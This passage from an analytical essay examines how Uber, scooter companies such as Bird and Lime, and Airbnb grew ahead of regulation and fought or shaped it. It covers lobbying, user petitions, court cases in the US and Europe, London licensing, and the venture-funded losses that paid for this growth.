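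Uber and Lyft reported spending between about $1.2 million and $2.3 million on lobbying in Texas in the first half of 2017. At most, that was about a quarter of what they had spent on the Austin vote, which they lost. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the lobbying, because the legislature's Republican majority was already inclined to overrule a liberal city, and the companies' departure had given it a reason to act. Still, the legislature overrode Austin's voters only a year after they had decided the exact question Uber wanted to put to them.

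### Whether users or lobbyists did more

*Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that 77.5% approved ride-hailing companies and that established interest groups limited this acceptance only somewhat. Wolf (2022), in *City Power in the Age of Silicon Valley*, found that almost half of the cities he studied did not regulate Uber at all. Cities were more likely to regulate it if they had a history of strict taxi regulation or drivers had protested, and they became more likely to do so over time. The increase over time suggests that later cities learned from earlier ones, which is a disadvantage for a firm that enters markets one by one.

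In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018), Collier, Dubal and Carter studied cities, state legislatures and courts together and described a two-step pattern. Uber first successfully disregarded the taxi rules while they were still on the books. Officials then wrote separate and usually lighter rules for Uber and left taxis under the old ones. The paper calls this "challenger capture". In ordinary regulatory capture, an established industry gains control of its regulators and uses them to keep out competitors, but here the newcomer largely got the rules it wanted.

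They also describe Uber as a surrogate for its riders and drivers. Uber spoke for them in politics but chose which of their interests to raise. Drivers would sign its petitions because they generally wanted Uber to stay in business. Many also wanted higher pay, but Uber had no reason to organize a petition for that. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017) explains why drivers found it so hard to organize themselves. They worked alone and at different hours, and many left within a year. Most of their protests were small, often with fewer than 30 people. San Francisco drivers who tried to boycott the app during the 2016 Super Bowl had another problem. Fares rise automatically when drivers are scarce, so the more drivers joined the boycott, the more others could earn by working.

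*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of mobilizing users and hiring lobbyists. It covers the 50 states from 2012 to 2019, recording whether ride-hailing companies had asked users to petition the state government and what share of the state's registered lobbyists worked for those companies. It then examines whether the state had legalized ride-hailing and how many of four safety rules it had adopted: extra insurance, fingerprinting, commercial licences and yearly third-party vehicle inspections.

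| | Chance of legalization | Strictness of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked users to petition the state | More than four times as high | More than 75% higher |
| One standard deviation more lobbying | Almost 50% higher | 20% lower |

User campaigns and lobbying were therefore both associated with legal status, but campaigns were also associated with stricter rules and lobbying with looser ones. The sizes in the two rows are not directly comparable, because a campaign either happened or didn't, while lobbying could increase by any amount. Uber also chose where to campaign, and may have done so mainly in states already inclined to be strict. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where Uber would campaign, but they make no causal claim.

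Two of their smaller findings help explain the pattern. The association with stricter rules appeared only where users could edit the message they sent to legislators, so some riders may have used the chance to ask for better safety. The number of signatures predicted neither outcome, though the signature data were poor. If that finding is right, the 25,000 signatures in Illinois mattered mostly as a sign that people were paying attention, and a few thousand might have had the same effect.

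Uber's user campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of lobbyists kept rising. Wen and colleagues think Uber may have learned about the risks of mobilizing its users. A simpler explanation is that most states had legalized the service by then, which left less for users to demand. On this evidence, user campaigns were most useful for getting a service legalized, and lobbyists were better at settling the terms.

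### New York reverses itself

Barry and Pollman wrote in 2016 that Uber had won in New York "at least for the time being". On 8 August 2018 the city council voted to stop issuing most new ride-hailing licences for a year, exempting wheelchair-accessible cars. The city later extended the cap. The council also told the taxi commission to set minimum pay for drivers. The Ringer (2018) reported that the commission was expected to choose $17.22 an hour, which would raise the median driver's pay by more than 20%.

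Uber still had its app and its customers, so its opponents must have become stronger. In a summary of his research for the Marxist Sociology Blog (2022), Wolf gives much of the credit to the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which had represented taxi drivers and began recruiting Uber drivers as well. Both groups were earning less as the number of cars grew. Nine drivers killed themselves, and the alliance publicized their stories. Environmentalists joined in when it became clear that Uber had caused much of the increase in the city's traffic. Seidl (2020), in *The Politics of Platform Capitalism*, also concludes from the New York case that the success of regulation depended on how broad a coalition each side could build.

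Collier and colleagues are more sceptical of the alliance. They point out that it demanded employee status for Uber drivers but had never done so for taxi drivers, and they think this was partly to protect taxis from competition. The Uber drivers' complaints were no less real, but the drivers were again relying on an organization with its own interests.

The three-year delay still helped Uber. The cap limited new cars but left existing ones on the road, so Uber kept the growth it had achieved since de Blasio's first attempt. A cap also makes it harder for new competitors to enter.

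### California and the status of drivers

The argument that Uber only supplied software had largely succeeded against taxi law, but it did worse against employment law in California. Assembly Bill 5, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2019, treated a worker as an employee unless the company could prove that it did not control the work, that the work fell outside its usual business, and that the worker had an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition was very hard for Uber to meet because its business depended on drivers carrying passengers.

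Uber kept treating its drivers as contractors anyway, and the state sued. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply. Both said they would have to suspend service in California, but an appeals court put the order on hold just before they were due to do so. The delay kept both services running until the November election, when voters would decide on Proposition 22.

Uber and several other app companies had drafted the measure. It declared that their drivers were independent contractors and gave them some benefits in exchange, including a guaranteed 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on a trip or driving to one, but not for time spent waiting. The companies spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and won with about 58.6% of the vote. They had also made the measure hard to undo by requiring a seven-eighths majority for the legislature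 to amend it.

The companies heavily outspent their opponents in both places, but they lost in Austin and later won in California, so money alone can't explain the difference. Austin voters were deciding whether to remove a safety check. Californians voted on Proposition 22, which offered drivers new benefits, after the companies had warned that many drivers would lose their work and that riders would pay more.

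A union and several drivers challenged the measure, arguing that the state constitution gives the legislature control over workers' compensation. A trial judge agreed with them in 2021, but an appeals court disagreed in 2023. On 25 July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the drivers' contractor status, holding that voters could also legislate on workers' compensation. However, the appeals court had struck out a clause that would have made it very hard for the legislature to let drivers bargain collectively, so unions could still seek bargaining rights there.

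Independent contractors who bargain collectively risk violating antitrust law, because they can be treated as separate businesses agreeing on prices. A state can reduce that risk by authorizing and supervising the bargaining. Massachusetts voters approved such a system for ride-hailing drivers in November 2024. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a similar law in October 2025, and since January 2026 the state's roughly 800,000 drivers have had the right to form a union and negotiate with the companies while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition to the California bill as part of a deal that also cut the insurance they must carry for accidents caused by uninsured drivers, from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident.

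## Uber in European courts and licensing offices

In the United States, Uber often won by persuading a state legislature to overrule a city. In Europe, it argued that European Union law overrode national taxi rules, but the EU's highest court rejected that argument in December 2017. By then, national courts and police had closed Uber's cheapest service in much of western Europe.

### UberPop and the Uber Files

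UberPop let people without a professional licence carry passengers in their own cars, as UberX did in America. In December 2014 a judge in Madrid ordered Uber to stop the service in Spain, and courts in Frankfurt and Milan banned it across Germany and Italy the following spring. Taxi associations and companies brought these cases, arguing that Uber competed unfairly by ignoring licensing rules that they had to follow. Uber's American tactics helped little here because taxi firms could go to a judge without waiting for a mayor or council to act.

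A French statute of October 2014 made it a crime to organize rides with unlicensed drivers, with penalties of up to two years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Uber kept UberPop running for another nine months. In June 2015 taxi drivers blocked roads and attacked cars, and police detained two of Uber's senior managers. Uber suspended the service on 3 July, about 17 months after launching it in Paris. A court later fined the company €800,000, half of it suspended, and fined both managers.

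Uber also lobbied European politicians in private. In July 2022 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing stories from the Uber Files, about 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017 leaked by Mark MacGann, who had run Uber's lobbying in Europe. The documents show that Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister, had several undisclosed meetings with the company. Around the time UberPop closed, he texted Uber's chief executive that the interior minister had accepted a "deal". The government later cut the required training for new private-hire drivers from 250 hours to seven. Macron defended the contacts as part of his job. Other messages suggest that Neelie Kroes, a former vice-president of the European Commission, helped Uber with Dutch officials while EU rules still restricted her lobbying, which she denied.

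Even with a sympathetic minister, Uber won only an easier licence for professional drivers, not the legalization of unlicensed ones. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where lobbying was associated with looser rules, but in France Uber had to give up its original service first.

### Elite Taxi and Uber France

Uber's main legal hope was a case from Barcelona. In October 2014 Élite Taxi, a taxi drivers' association, sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition because neither Uber nor its drivers had the licences the city required. The Barcelona court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what kind of service Uber provided. The answer would determine whether Uber needed a licence.

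Uber said it provided an "information society service", which in EU law means a service normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the customer's request. A member state can restrict such a service from another EU country only for listed reasons, such as public security or consumer protection. Before doing so, it normally has to notify the European Commission and ask the other country to act. Uber ran its European business from the Netherlands, so Spain would first have had to ask the Dutch government to act. A separate directive limits the licences that a state can demand from service companies in general. Neither protection covers transport, so a ruling that Uber was not a transport service would have weakened taxi licensing across the EU.

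In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a separate service from driving the passenger. But it held that Uber did more than connect people. Uber had created the market, because without the app these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used them. Uber also had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver a share, and could exclude drivers whose conduct or cars fell short. The court therefore held that the app was part of a larger service whose main component was transport.

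The point about creating the market is weaker than the one about controlling prices and drivers, since an auction website also attracts sellers who would otherwise never have sold anything. Giving up that control would have helped Uber's case but made its service less appealing, since passengers were willing to get into a stranger's car partly because Uber fixed the fare and removed bad drivers. Airbnb, whose hosts set their own prices, won a similar argument in the same court in 2019.

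A private prosecution in Lille tested the ruling's limits a few months later. Uber relied on an EU rule that a state can't enforce certain new regulations of digital services unless it has told the Commission about them in advance. France hadn't done so for its 2014 statute. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Uber's argument in *Uber France SAS* (2018). It found that UberPop was essentially the same service as the one in Barcelona, so the statute concerned transport and France had no duty to notify the Commission. France could therefore prosecute Uber's local managers, as Reuters' *Uber loses EU court case in fight against French criminal charges* (2018) reported.

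Neither judgment banned Uber. The EU had no common rules for urban taxi services, so each country could write its own, and a few welcomed ride-hailing. Estonia created a legal category for it in 2017, and Finland loosened its taxi law in 2018. Uber could still try to change the law country by country, but it could no longer do so across the EU with one case.

### London

Uber entered London with permission. Companies that take bookings for minicabs (private-hire cars) there need an operator's licence from Transport for London (TfL), and the drivers need their own licences. TfL gave Uber a five-year licence in May 2012, when the company was very small. About 300 drivers had registered by the end of that year and about 48,000 by February 2018, according to Uber's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), its written case for a court appeal. Nearly 3.6 million people took an Uber trip in one twelve-week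 period.

TfL refused to renew Uber's licence on 22 September 2017, although by American standards the company was too big to ban. It had extended the licence for four months while it made enquiries. The law allows a licence only for a "fit and proper" operator. TfL thought Uber had misled it in 2014 about how the company accepted bookings, and had not been open about Greyball, software Uber had used elsewhere to avoid inspectors. TfL also criticized how Uber reported serious crimes and arranged checks on drivers' health and criminal records.

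Uber responded much as it had in New York. It warned drivers in *TfL's decision and what it means for you* that the decision could put more than 40,000 of them out of work and deprive 3.5 million Londoners of affordable transport. Its petition collected almost a million signatures. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, replied in *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017) that TfL had made the decision independently, and he supported it.

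The petition seems to have harmed Uber's case. When the appeal reached court in June 2018, Uber accepted that the refusal had been justified and said it regretted the campaign. Chief Magistrate Emma Arbuthnot still criticized the company for having "tried to whip up public outcry", according to HuffPost's *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London*. She gave it a 15-month licence with strict conditions. Uber had a tactical reason to apologize. The court had to decide whether the company was fit at the time of the hearing, so admitting old mistakes did it little harm if it could show that it had since reformed.

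A flaw in Uber's systems later let people put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers as those drivers. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper to hold* (2019) reports at least 14,000 of these trips, all uninsured. The judgment in Westminster Magistrates' Court's *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020) gives the exact figure as 14,788 trips by 24 people. Uber had given TfL the impression that it had fixed the flaw when it hadn't. After a two-month extension, TfL refused the licence again on 25 November 2019.

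In September 2020, a judge found Uber fit and proper "despite historical failings" and restored its licence for 18 months, The Independent reported. TfL renewed the licence for 30 months in March 2022. It granted another 30 months in September 2024, according to the Institute of Licensing's *Uber granted fresh operating licence by Transport for London 'with conditions'* (2024), so the current licence runs until March 2027. An operator's licence normally lasts five years, but Uber has not had a five-year licence since its first expired.

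### What a renewable licence did

Uber's licence expired unless TfL renewed it, so Uber had to prove its fitness each time. A ban would have been a single decision that TfL had to defend against everything Uber could do to fight it. TfL could also restrict a licence instead of refusing it. It shortened the term, required regular reports on breaches, and had attached 20 conditions by September 2019. It commissioned an outside review of how Uber managed changes to its software, and Uber then hired KPMG, an accounting firm, to check its fixes.

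Some evidence suggests that this changed the company's conduct. Recorded breaches fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020, though the fall probably exaggerates the improvement, since far fewer people were travelling during the first Covid lockdown. The chair of Uber's London board, an outsider who joined after the first refusal, admitted in court that some of the changes were reactions to TfL rather than Uber's own initiative. A new global chief executive had also arrived in 2017 promising to reform the company, so the changes were not all due to TfL.

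London's regulator, Transport for London (TfL), twice refused Uber a licence, but Uber could legally keep operating while it appealed. It did so for about nine months after the first refusal and ten after the second, so its service never stopped. This may be part of why TfL could refuse at all, since passengers kept their rides while the case was in court and had less reason to be angry with the mayor.

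### From drivers' status to the Platform Work Directive

Uber's argument that it merely ran software failed again in the UK Supreme Court on 19 February 2021. In *Uber v Aslam*, the judges unanimously held that the drivers who had sued were "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed. Workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday but generally can't claim unfair dismissal. The judges looked at how the work was done rather than at Uber's contracts, which described the drivers as independent businesses. Uber set the fares, wrote the terms, penalized drivers who turned down too many trips, and used passengers' ratings to decide who could keep driving. The court in the Barcelona case had relied on much the same facts.

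The following month, Uber began giving its British drivers holiday pay and guaranteeing them the minimum wage, but it counted their time only from when they accepted a trip. The court had held that a driver could be working while logged in and waiting for a trip. California's Proposition 22 also excluded waiting time.

The EU has since tried to settle the question for all its members with the Platform Work Directive of 2024. Countries must presume that people who work through an app are employees if the company controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites official estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and that companies wrongly classify one in five of them as independent contractors.

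Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by EUobserver, a Brussels news site, summarized in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said France would be late. The Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, though that takes years. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive protecting whistleblowers.

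Companies may also find ways around the presumption. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) discuss German food delivery, where riders may work for a subcontractor rather than for the platform. They favour making platforms employ riders directly. The same problem could arise with Uber, which relies on rental-car companies to supply its drivers in Germany.

### Did Uber really lose?

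A sceptic could say these defeats hardly mattered, because Uber kept its customers. It went back to Madrid in 2016 with licensed private-hire drivers. It left Barcelona in 2019, when the Catalan government required passengers to book private-hire cars at least 15 minutes ahead, and returned in 2021 by connecting customers with ordinary taxis. More than 100,000 drivers in the UK were using the app by September 2024, 70% more than in 2021, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024). Uber has also kept most of its earlier gains. In October 2026 the High Court in London rejected claims worth about £340 million from black-cab drivers and former minicab businesses, who said Uber had operated unlawfully. The claims failed because they were brought too late, according to Law360's *Uber Defeats £340M Claim From UK Cab Drivers*.

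The sceptic is right about market share, but Uber's business has changed. In most of western Europe, it can no longer recruit anyone with a car and spare time, as it did to expand so quickly in America. It has to compete for drivers who already hold a licence or wait for new ones to get one. In Britain it must pay drivers the minimum wage and holiday pay, and since a High Court ruling in December 2021 it has had to contract directly with its London passengers instead of acting as the driver's booking agent. Regulators also supervise how it uses software to manage drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined it €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

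Uber's survival on these terms casts doubt on its claim to American legislators that its service could not work under rules like fingerprint checks and professional licences. The comparison is imperfect because London doesn't limit the number of minicab drivers, whereas many American cities had a fixed number of taxi medallions. A licence that any qualified person can get raises Uber's costs, but a fixed quota could have kept it out altogether. Uber has waited for permission for its next London service. TfL licensed the self-driving cars for that service, which use software from the British company Wayve, months before they were due to carry passengers (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*).

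## Growth paid for by investors, and scooters launched without permits

Uber could pay its drivers' fines and spend years in court because investors covered its losses. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) estimates that Uber raised about $24 billion before listing its shares in 2019. Uber spent much of that money keeping fares below the cost of a ride.

### How losses buy time

Venture capital funds buy shares in young private companies. They expect most of these companies to fail or grow slowly, so they need one or two very large successes to make up for the rest. They are therefore willing to fund years of losses if a company might dominate a large market.

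For a firm with doubtful legal status, selling at a loss also brings political protection. Barry and Pollman cite a Wired article that described Uber's price cuts as "cultivating constituents". As a ban becomes less likely, the company becomes more valuable, so it can raise more money for further discounts.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a firm will be worth $10 billion if its business becomes legal and nothing if officials close it. If investors think it has a 20% chance of becoming legal, they should value it at $2 billion, and raising $600 million would mean selling 30% of the company. If users' support raises the chance to 60%, raising the same amount would mean selling only 10%. A serious legal defeat has the opposite effect, making it more expensive to raise money just when the firm needs it.

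Uber's history fits this account. In 2013, the year California created a legal category for ride-hailing, Uber raised $258 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Its private valuation later reached $76 billion. But Uber was also gaining users quickly, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from better legal prospects.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh popularized the term for this kind of growth in their 2018 book *Blitzscaling*. A company that blitzscales puts speed ahead of efficiency before it knows whether the business will work. It accepts waste and large losses because it expects that whichever firm gets very large first will be hard to displace. Hoffman and Yeh recommend this only when the potential gain is large and moving slowly is the greater risk. A regulatory entrepreneur takes a legal risk as well as this commercial one.

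Competition can push even a reluctant firm into regulatory entrepreneurship. Uber began with licensed professional drivers, and when Sidecar and Lyft started using ordinary people's cars, Uber asked San Francisco's regulators to shut them down. The regulators didn't, so Uber copied its rivals.

### Predatory pricing or building a network

Uber's filing for its stock market listing shows operating losses of $644 million in 2014, twice as much in 2015, and between $3 billion and $4.1 billion in each of the next three years. It lost another $8.6 billion in 2019, partly because the listing triggered large share awards to employees, and about $10.5 billion from 2020 to 2022. Its operating losses from 2014 to 2022 totaled roughly $31 billion. Uber reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2023.

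Wansley and Weinstein, two American law professors, argue that this was a form of predatory pricing. In the traditional version, a rich company sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then raises prices enough to recover its losses. American courts rarely punish this, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that a plaintiff must show the company had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses.

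Wansley and Weinstein think venture capital removes the need for that last step. Early investors can make money by selling their shares to someone who believes the company will eventually charge monopoly prices, whether or not it ever does. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, invested $9 million in Uber in 2011 and made about $5.8 billion. Later investors did worse at first, since Uber finished its first day on the stock market worth $69.7 billion, less than its last private valuation. Wansley and Weinstein would prefer to drop the 1993 requirement. Failing that, they would let a plaintiff meet it by showing that investors had bought shares expecting the company to recover its losses.

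Their argument also applies to legal risk. An early investor can sell before a court or legislature decides whether the business may continue, so that investor has less reason to care how the dispute ends.

Defenders of the subsidies reply that the money built something useful. A ride-hailing app with ten drivers is nearly worthless because riders wait too long, and drivers won't join an app with no riders. Paying both groups to join solves this problem. Once enough people use the app, riders wait less and drivers spend less time without a passenger, and these benefits can continue after the discounts end.

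Wansley and Weinstein accept that new networks may need subsidies, but they say Uber kept paying them long after it had enough drivers and riders. Uber also used subsidies to target Lyft. Its employees created fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying nearby drivers so that Uber could outbid it. Many people used both apps, so Uber's larger network did little to stop them from switching.

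They were too pessimistic about Uber's finances. They wrote just after its first operating profit and doubted that the profits would last. AlphaStreet reported a net profit of $10.05 billion for 2025, on revenue of $52.02 billion. That overstates how well the business did, because it included a $4.9 billion tax benefit, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). But Uber also reported $9.8 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. In the third quarter of 2026 its operating profit was $1.4 billion. At that rate it would take more than five years to earn as much as it lost from 2014 to 2022. Still, when Uber reported its 2025 results, its market value was about $156 billion, more than twice that on its first day of trading, so it is hard to argue that everyone who bought from the early investors was fooled.

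The profits don't show whether the low fares were predatory, because both a monopoly and a useful network can make money, and Uber's accounts also include food delivery. Uber and Lyft fares rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, which looks like the second stage of predatory pricing, but the news report that Wansley and Weinstein cite for the increase attributed it to a driver shortage. The evidence that Uber targeted Lyft is stronger than the evidence that passengers later paid monopoly prices.

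Wansley and Weinstein also point out that changing the law gave Uber no lasting advantage over its competitors. Uber's investors had paid for the change, but once a state legalized ride-hailing, Lyft and any taxi company willing to change its business could operate under the same rules. To profit, Uber needed to have most of the customers by the time the law changed, which was another reason to keep fares low.

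### A race between users and regulators

A simple model with invented figures shows why growth can matter more than the legal merits. Suppose a service starts with 1,000 users and doubles every month, and officials will not dare to ban it once it has 100,000. After *t* months it has 1,000 × 2^*t* users, so it reaches the threshold after about 6.6 months. A regulator who acts after 6 months, when the service has 64,000 users, can still stop it, but one who acts after 12 months is too late, because by then it has about 4.1 million.

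| Time for users to double | Months to reach 100,000 users | Users after 6 months | Users after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.6 | 64,000 | 4.1 million |
| 2 months | 13.3 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 months | 19.9 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The growth rate matters much more than the exact threshold. Officials would gain only one month to act if they were willing to ban a service with 200,000 users, but more than six months if users doubled every two months instead of every month.

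Fast growth is expensive when the firm loses money on each user. If the service loses $10 a month on every user, it loses $10,000 in the first month, $640,000 a month when it has 64,000 users, and about $41 million a month by the end of the year. Few founders could pay that themselves. An AI-run firm might spend less to enter each market, but it would still have to pay for any discounts.

The model leaves out saturation. Few cities have 4.1 million people who want the same service, and growth slows once the keenest customers have joined. The model also assumes that users will speak up for the service. Someone who likes a cheap ride may not bother to write to the mayor, and if only 1% of users write, 100,000 users produce 1,000 messages. There may be no fixed threshold, since Wen and colleagues found that the number of signatures on ride-hailing petitions did not predict whether states legalized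 the service. The regulator's timing isn't fixed either, because a service that grows quickly attracts attention sooner.

The model also includes only supporters. Electric scooter companies soon learned that a product gains opponents as it grows if it annoys people who don't use it.

### Bird in Santa Monica

Travis VanderZanden had been an executive at Lyft and Uber before he founded Bird. In September 2017 the company put its first electric scooters on the streets of Santa Monica, California. Riders found and unlocked a scooter with an app, then left it on the pavement at the end of the trip. Bird paid contractors to collect the scooters and charge them overnight.

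Investors gave Bird about $565 million in four rounds between February and June 2018, the last at a valuation of $2 billion. Within 14 months of its founding, Bird operated in 120 cities. Rides were cheap, at $1 plus 10 to 15 cents a minute, but Wansley and Weinstein think the oversupply of scooters was a more important subsidy. Bird put out far more than it needed so that potential riders would always see one nearby, and accepted that people would damage or steal many of them.

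Santa Monica charged Bird with a misdemeanor for operating without a licence. In February 2018 Bird reached a plea deal and paid more than $300,000, about 2% of the $15 million it raised from investors that month, so it could easily treat the payment as a cost of entering the market.

Bird's riders helped it that summer. Santa Monica was choosing companies for an official trial, and a selection panel preferred Lyft and Jump, an Uber subsidiary, to Bird and its main rival, Lime. Bird and Lime switched off their scooters in the city for a day and urged riders to protest. The city then admitted all four companies.

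### San Francisco takes the scooters away

Bird, Lime and Spin launched scooters in San Francisco without permits in late March 2018. By mid-April the city attorney had sent them cease-and-desist letters, and city workers were impounding scooters that blocked the pavement. The city's legislators quickly passed a permit law, and the companies had to remove their scooters by early June.

The response lag was about ten weeks. A service doubling every month would grow about fivefold in that time, far less than the hundredfold growth in the invented example.

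Twelve companies applied for permits. On 30 August the city chose Scoot and Skip, neither of which had put scooters on its streets without permission. Scoot already rented electric mopeds there. Bird, Lime and Spin, which had created the local market, received no permits.

The companies that launched early were kept out of San Francisco for only about a year. Bird bought Scoot in 2019, and that autumn the city's next round of permits went to Lime, Spin, Jump and Scoot. Skip, which had followed the rules, lost its permit.

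### Why cities had the advantage

Cities could stop scooters more easily than Uber cars. To stop an Uber driver, an inspector had to find an ordinary-looking car and prove that the driver was carrying a paying passenger. Uber could hide its cars from inspectors with Greyball and pay the fine if that failed. Bird's scooters stood unattended on public property with the company's name on them. Cities already had rules against blocking pavements, so their workers could impound the scooters without waiting for a court to decide what kind of business Bird was. An impounded scooter also earned nothing, so this hurt the company more directly than a modest fine.

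The scooters also inconvenienced people who didn't ride them, especially wheelchair users, whose way they blocked, and blind pedestrians, who could trip over them. Uber's cars worsened traffic too, but New Yorkers took years to connect the congestion with Uber, while people who tripped over a scooter knew immediately whom to blame. More scooters attracted more riders but also gave more residents a reason to complain.

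Scooter riders had less at stake than Uber's drivers, many of whom depended on the app for income. Riders could often walk or take a bus instead, and those who were visiting could not vote in local elections. Cities also had plenty of scooter companies to choose from, so if one threatened to leave, another would apply for its permit.

A popular service may have little political support. In 2023 Lime, Dott and Tier were running about 15,000 scooters in Paris under agreements with the city. The mayor held a referendum that April, and the companies offered free rides to encourage their customers to vote. About 89% of voters wanted the scooters gone, and only about 11,000 people voted to keep them. Turnout was below 8%, so the result is weak evidence of what most Parisians thought. The companies removed the scooters by the end of August.

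### Bird's bankruptcy and Lime's permits

Bird struggled with competition as well as regulators. Lime launched scooters in February 2018 with venture capital behind it, so Bird could not outspend all its rivals. Riders took whichever scooter was closer or cheaper, and any startup could buy similar machines from the same Chinese suppliers. In 2019 Bird more than doubled its price per minute, to 39 cents. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of $2.3 billion, but its shares collapsed, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2023.

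VanderZanden sold $44 million of his own shares in June 2018, the same month scooters had to be off San Francisco's streets. This supports Wansley and Weinstein's point that a founder can profit from rapid growth even if the company later fails.

Bird survived the bankruptcy under new owners and still competes with Lime, now the largest company in the business. Lime's parent, Neutron Holdings, said in its June 2026 prospectus that it rented scooters and electric bikes in about 230 cities in 29 countries. It had revenue of $886.7 million in 2025 and a net loss of $59.3 million. The company was worth $1.7 billion when it went public in July, according to Zawya's *Uber-backed Lime rides IPO wave to $1.7bln valuation in Nasdaq debut*. Investors had valued Bird at more than that in mid-2018.

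Lime's finances have since improved. *Lime surpasses $1bn in twelve-month revenue* (Musa, 2026) reports a profit of $44 million for the third quarter of 2026, with 447,000 vehicles in service. But summer is the busy season, and Lime lost $61.3 million in the first quarter.

The scooter companies did change the law, in that many cities now have permit systems for a service that barely existed before 2017, but the cities kept control of the permits. Lime has teams dedicated to winning permits, and it warns investors that many permits let a city suspend or revoke permission without giving a reason. Madrid revoked every scooter company's permit in 2024, and Prague banned parking shared scooters anywhere in the city from January 2026. Cities that removed scooters have generally let Lime keep its electric bikes, so it can lose one product without leaving the city. In April 2026 the UK Parliament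 passed a law giving local authorities in England, including Transport for London, more power to license these services. Transport for London had twice refused to renew Uber's licence.

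## Airbnb in San Francisco and New York

Airbnb, founded in San Francisco in 2008, lets people rent out a room or a whole home for a few nights and takes a fee from each booking. Many of these rentals were illegal in San Francisco and New York. Officials knew this, but unlike scooters, which city workers could pick up off the pavement, the rentals were inside private homes, and officials couldn't easily tell which ones.

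### Laws that hosts could ignore

San Francisco banned most rentals of less than 30 days in apartment buildings, to stop landlords turning homes into hotels. New York's rules also long predate the internet. A household may take in up to two paying guests, but only while a permanent occupant shares the home with them, according to *Testimony to the New York City Council Committee on Housing and Buildings* by Klossner (2025), who runs the Office of Special Enforcement, which polices the city's short-term rentals. In 2010 the state legislature made it explicit that nobody could rent out an entire apartment for less than 30 days in a building with three or more homes.

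Attorney General Eric Schneiderman subpoenaed Airbnb's New York records. A judge rejected his first demand as too broad, and Airbnb then gave him data without the hosts' names. His October 2014 report covered bookings from 2010 to mid-2014 and found that 72% of the homes appeared to have been rented illegally. Most hosts were, as Airbnb described them, ordinary people earning a little from their own homes, but the 6% who offered three or more homes took 37% of the revenue.

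Fining hosts one at a time was slow. Airbnb's website didn't show a home's exact address until a guest had booked it, so inspectors usually had to wait for a neighbour to complain. They then had to get inside the building and show that the people there were paying for a short stay. *Should NYC relax rules for short-term stays at private homes?* (Karp, 2025) cites an estimate of 60,000 illegal listings in New York in 2018. The city estimates that as many as 18,000 permanent homes were in illegal use by that year. The city's number is probably smaller because many listings were for single rooms or duplicated each other. Even 18,000 homes were far more than the inspectors could visit, while Airbnb had every address, date and payment in its database.

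### San Francisco votes for Airbnb

San Francisco legalized short-term rentals in October 2014. Hosts had to live in the home for most of the year, register with the city and carry insurance. They could rent out the whole home for up to 90 nights a year while they were away. Few hosts registered. According to Inverse, campaigners for tighter rules said 94% of Airbnb's 6,000 listings in the city were unregistered.

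Those campaigners put Proposition F on the November 2015 ballot. It would have cut the limit from 90 nights to 75, but its other terms were a greater threat to Airbnb. According to BuzzFeed News' *Airbnb Is Beating Regulations On Its Home Turf In San Francisco*, hosts and the company would have had to report regularly to the city, and neighbours could have sued each other over violations.

Airbnb spent $8.4 million against Proposition F, and over 2,000 volunteers knocked on more than 285,000 doors, according to Barry and Pollman. The campaign's billboards and television advertisements showed a neighbour spying through binoculars. The campaign's own consultants say in *How Airbnb Became A Mobilizing Tool In A Tech-Powered Victory*, published by Campaigns & Elections, that hosts also held house parties and canvassers had over 120,000 conversations with voters. Voters rejected the measure by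 55% to 45%.

Six months later, Uber and Lyft spent about the same amount in Austin and lost by a margin similar to Airbnb's win. Airbnb was defending an existing law, while Uber and Lyft wanted voters to replace one, so both electorates kept the rules they had. Proposition F is therefore weaker evidence of Airbnb's power over voters than the door-knocking suggests, although the company did have thousands of local hosts with income at stake.

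### Section 230 and the booking fee

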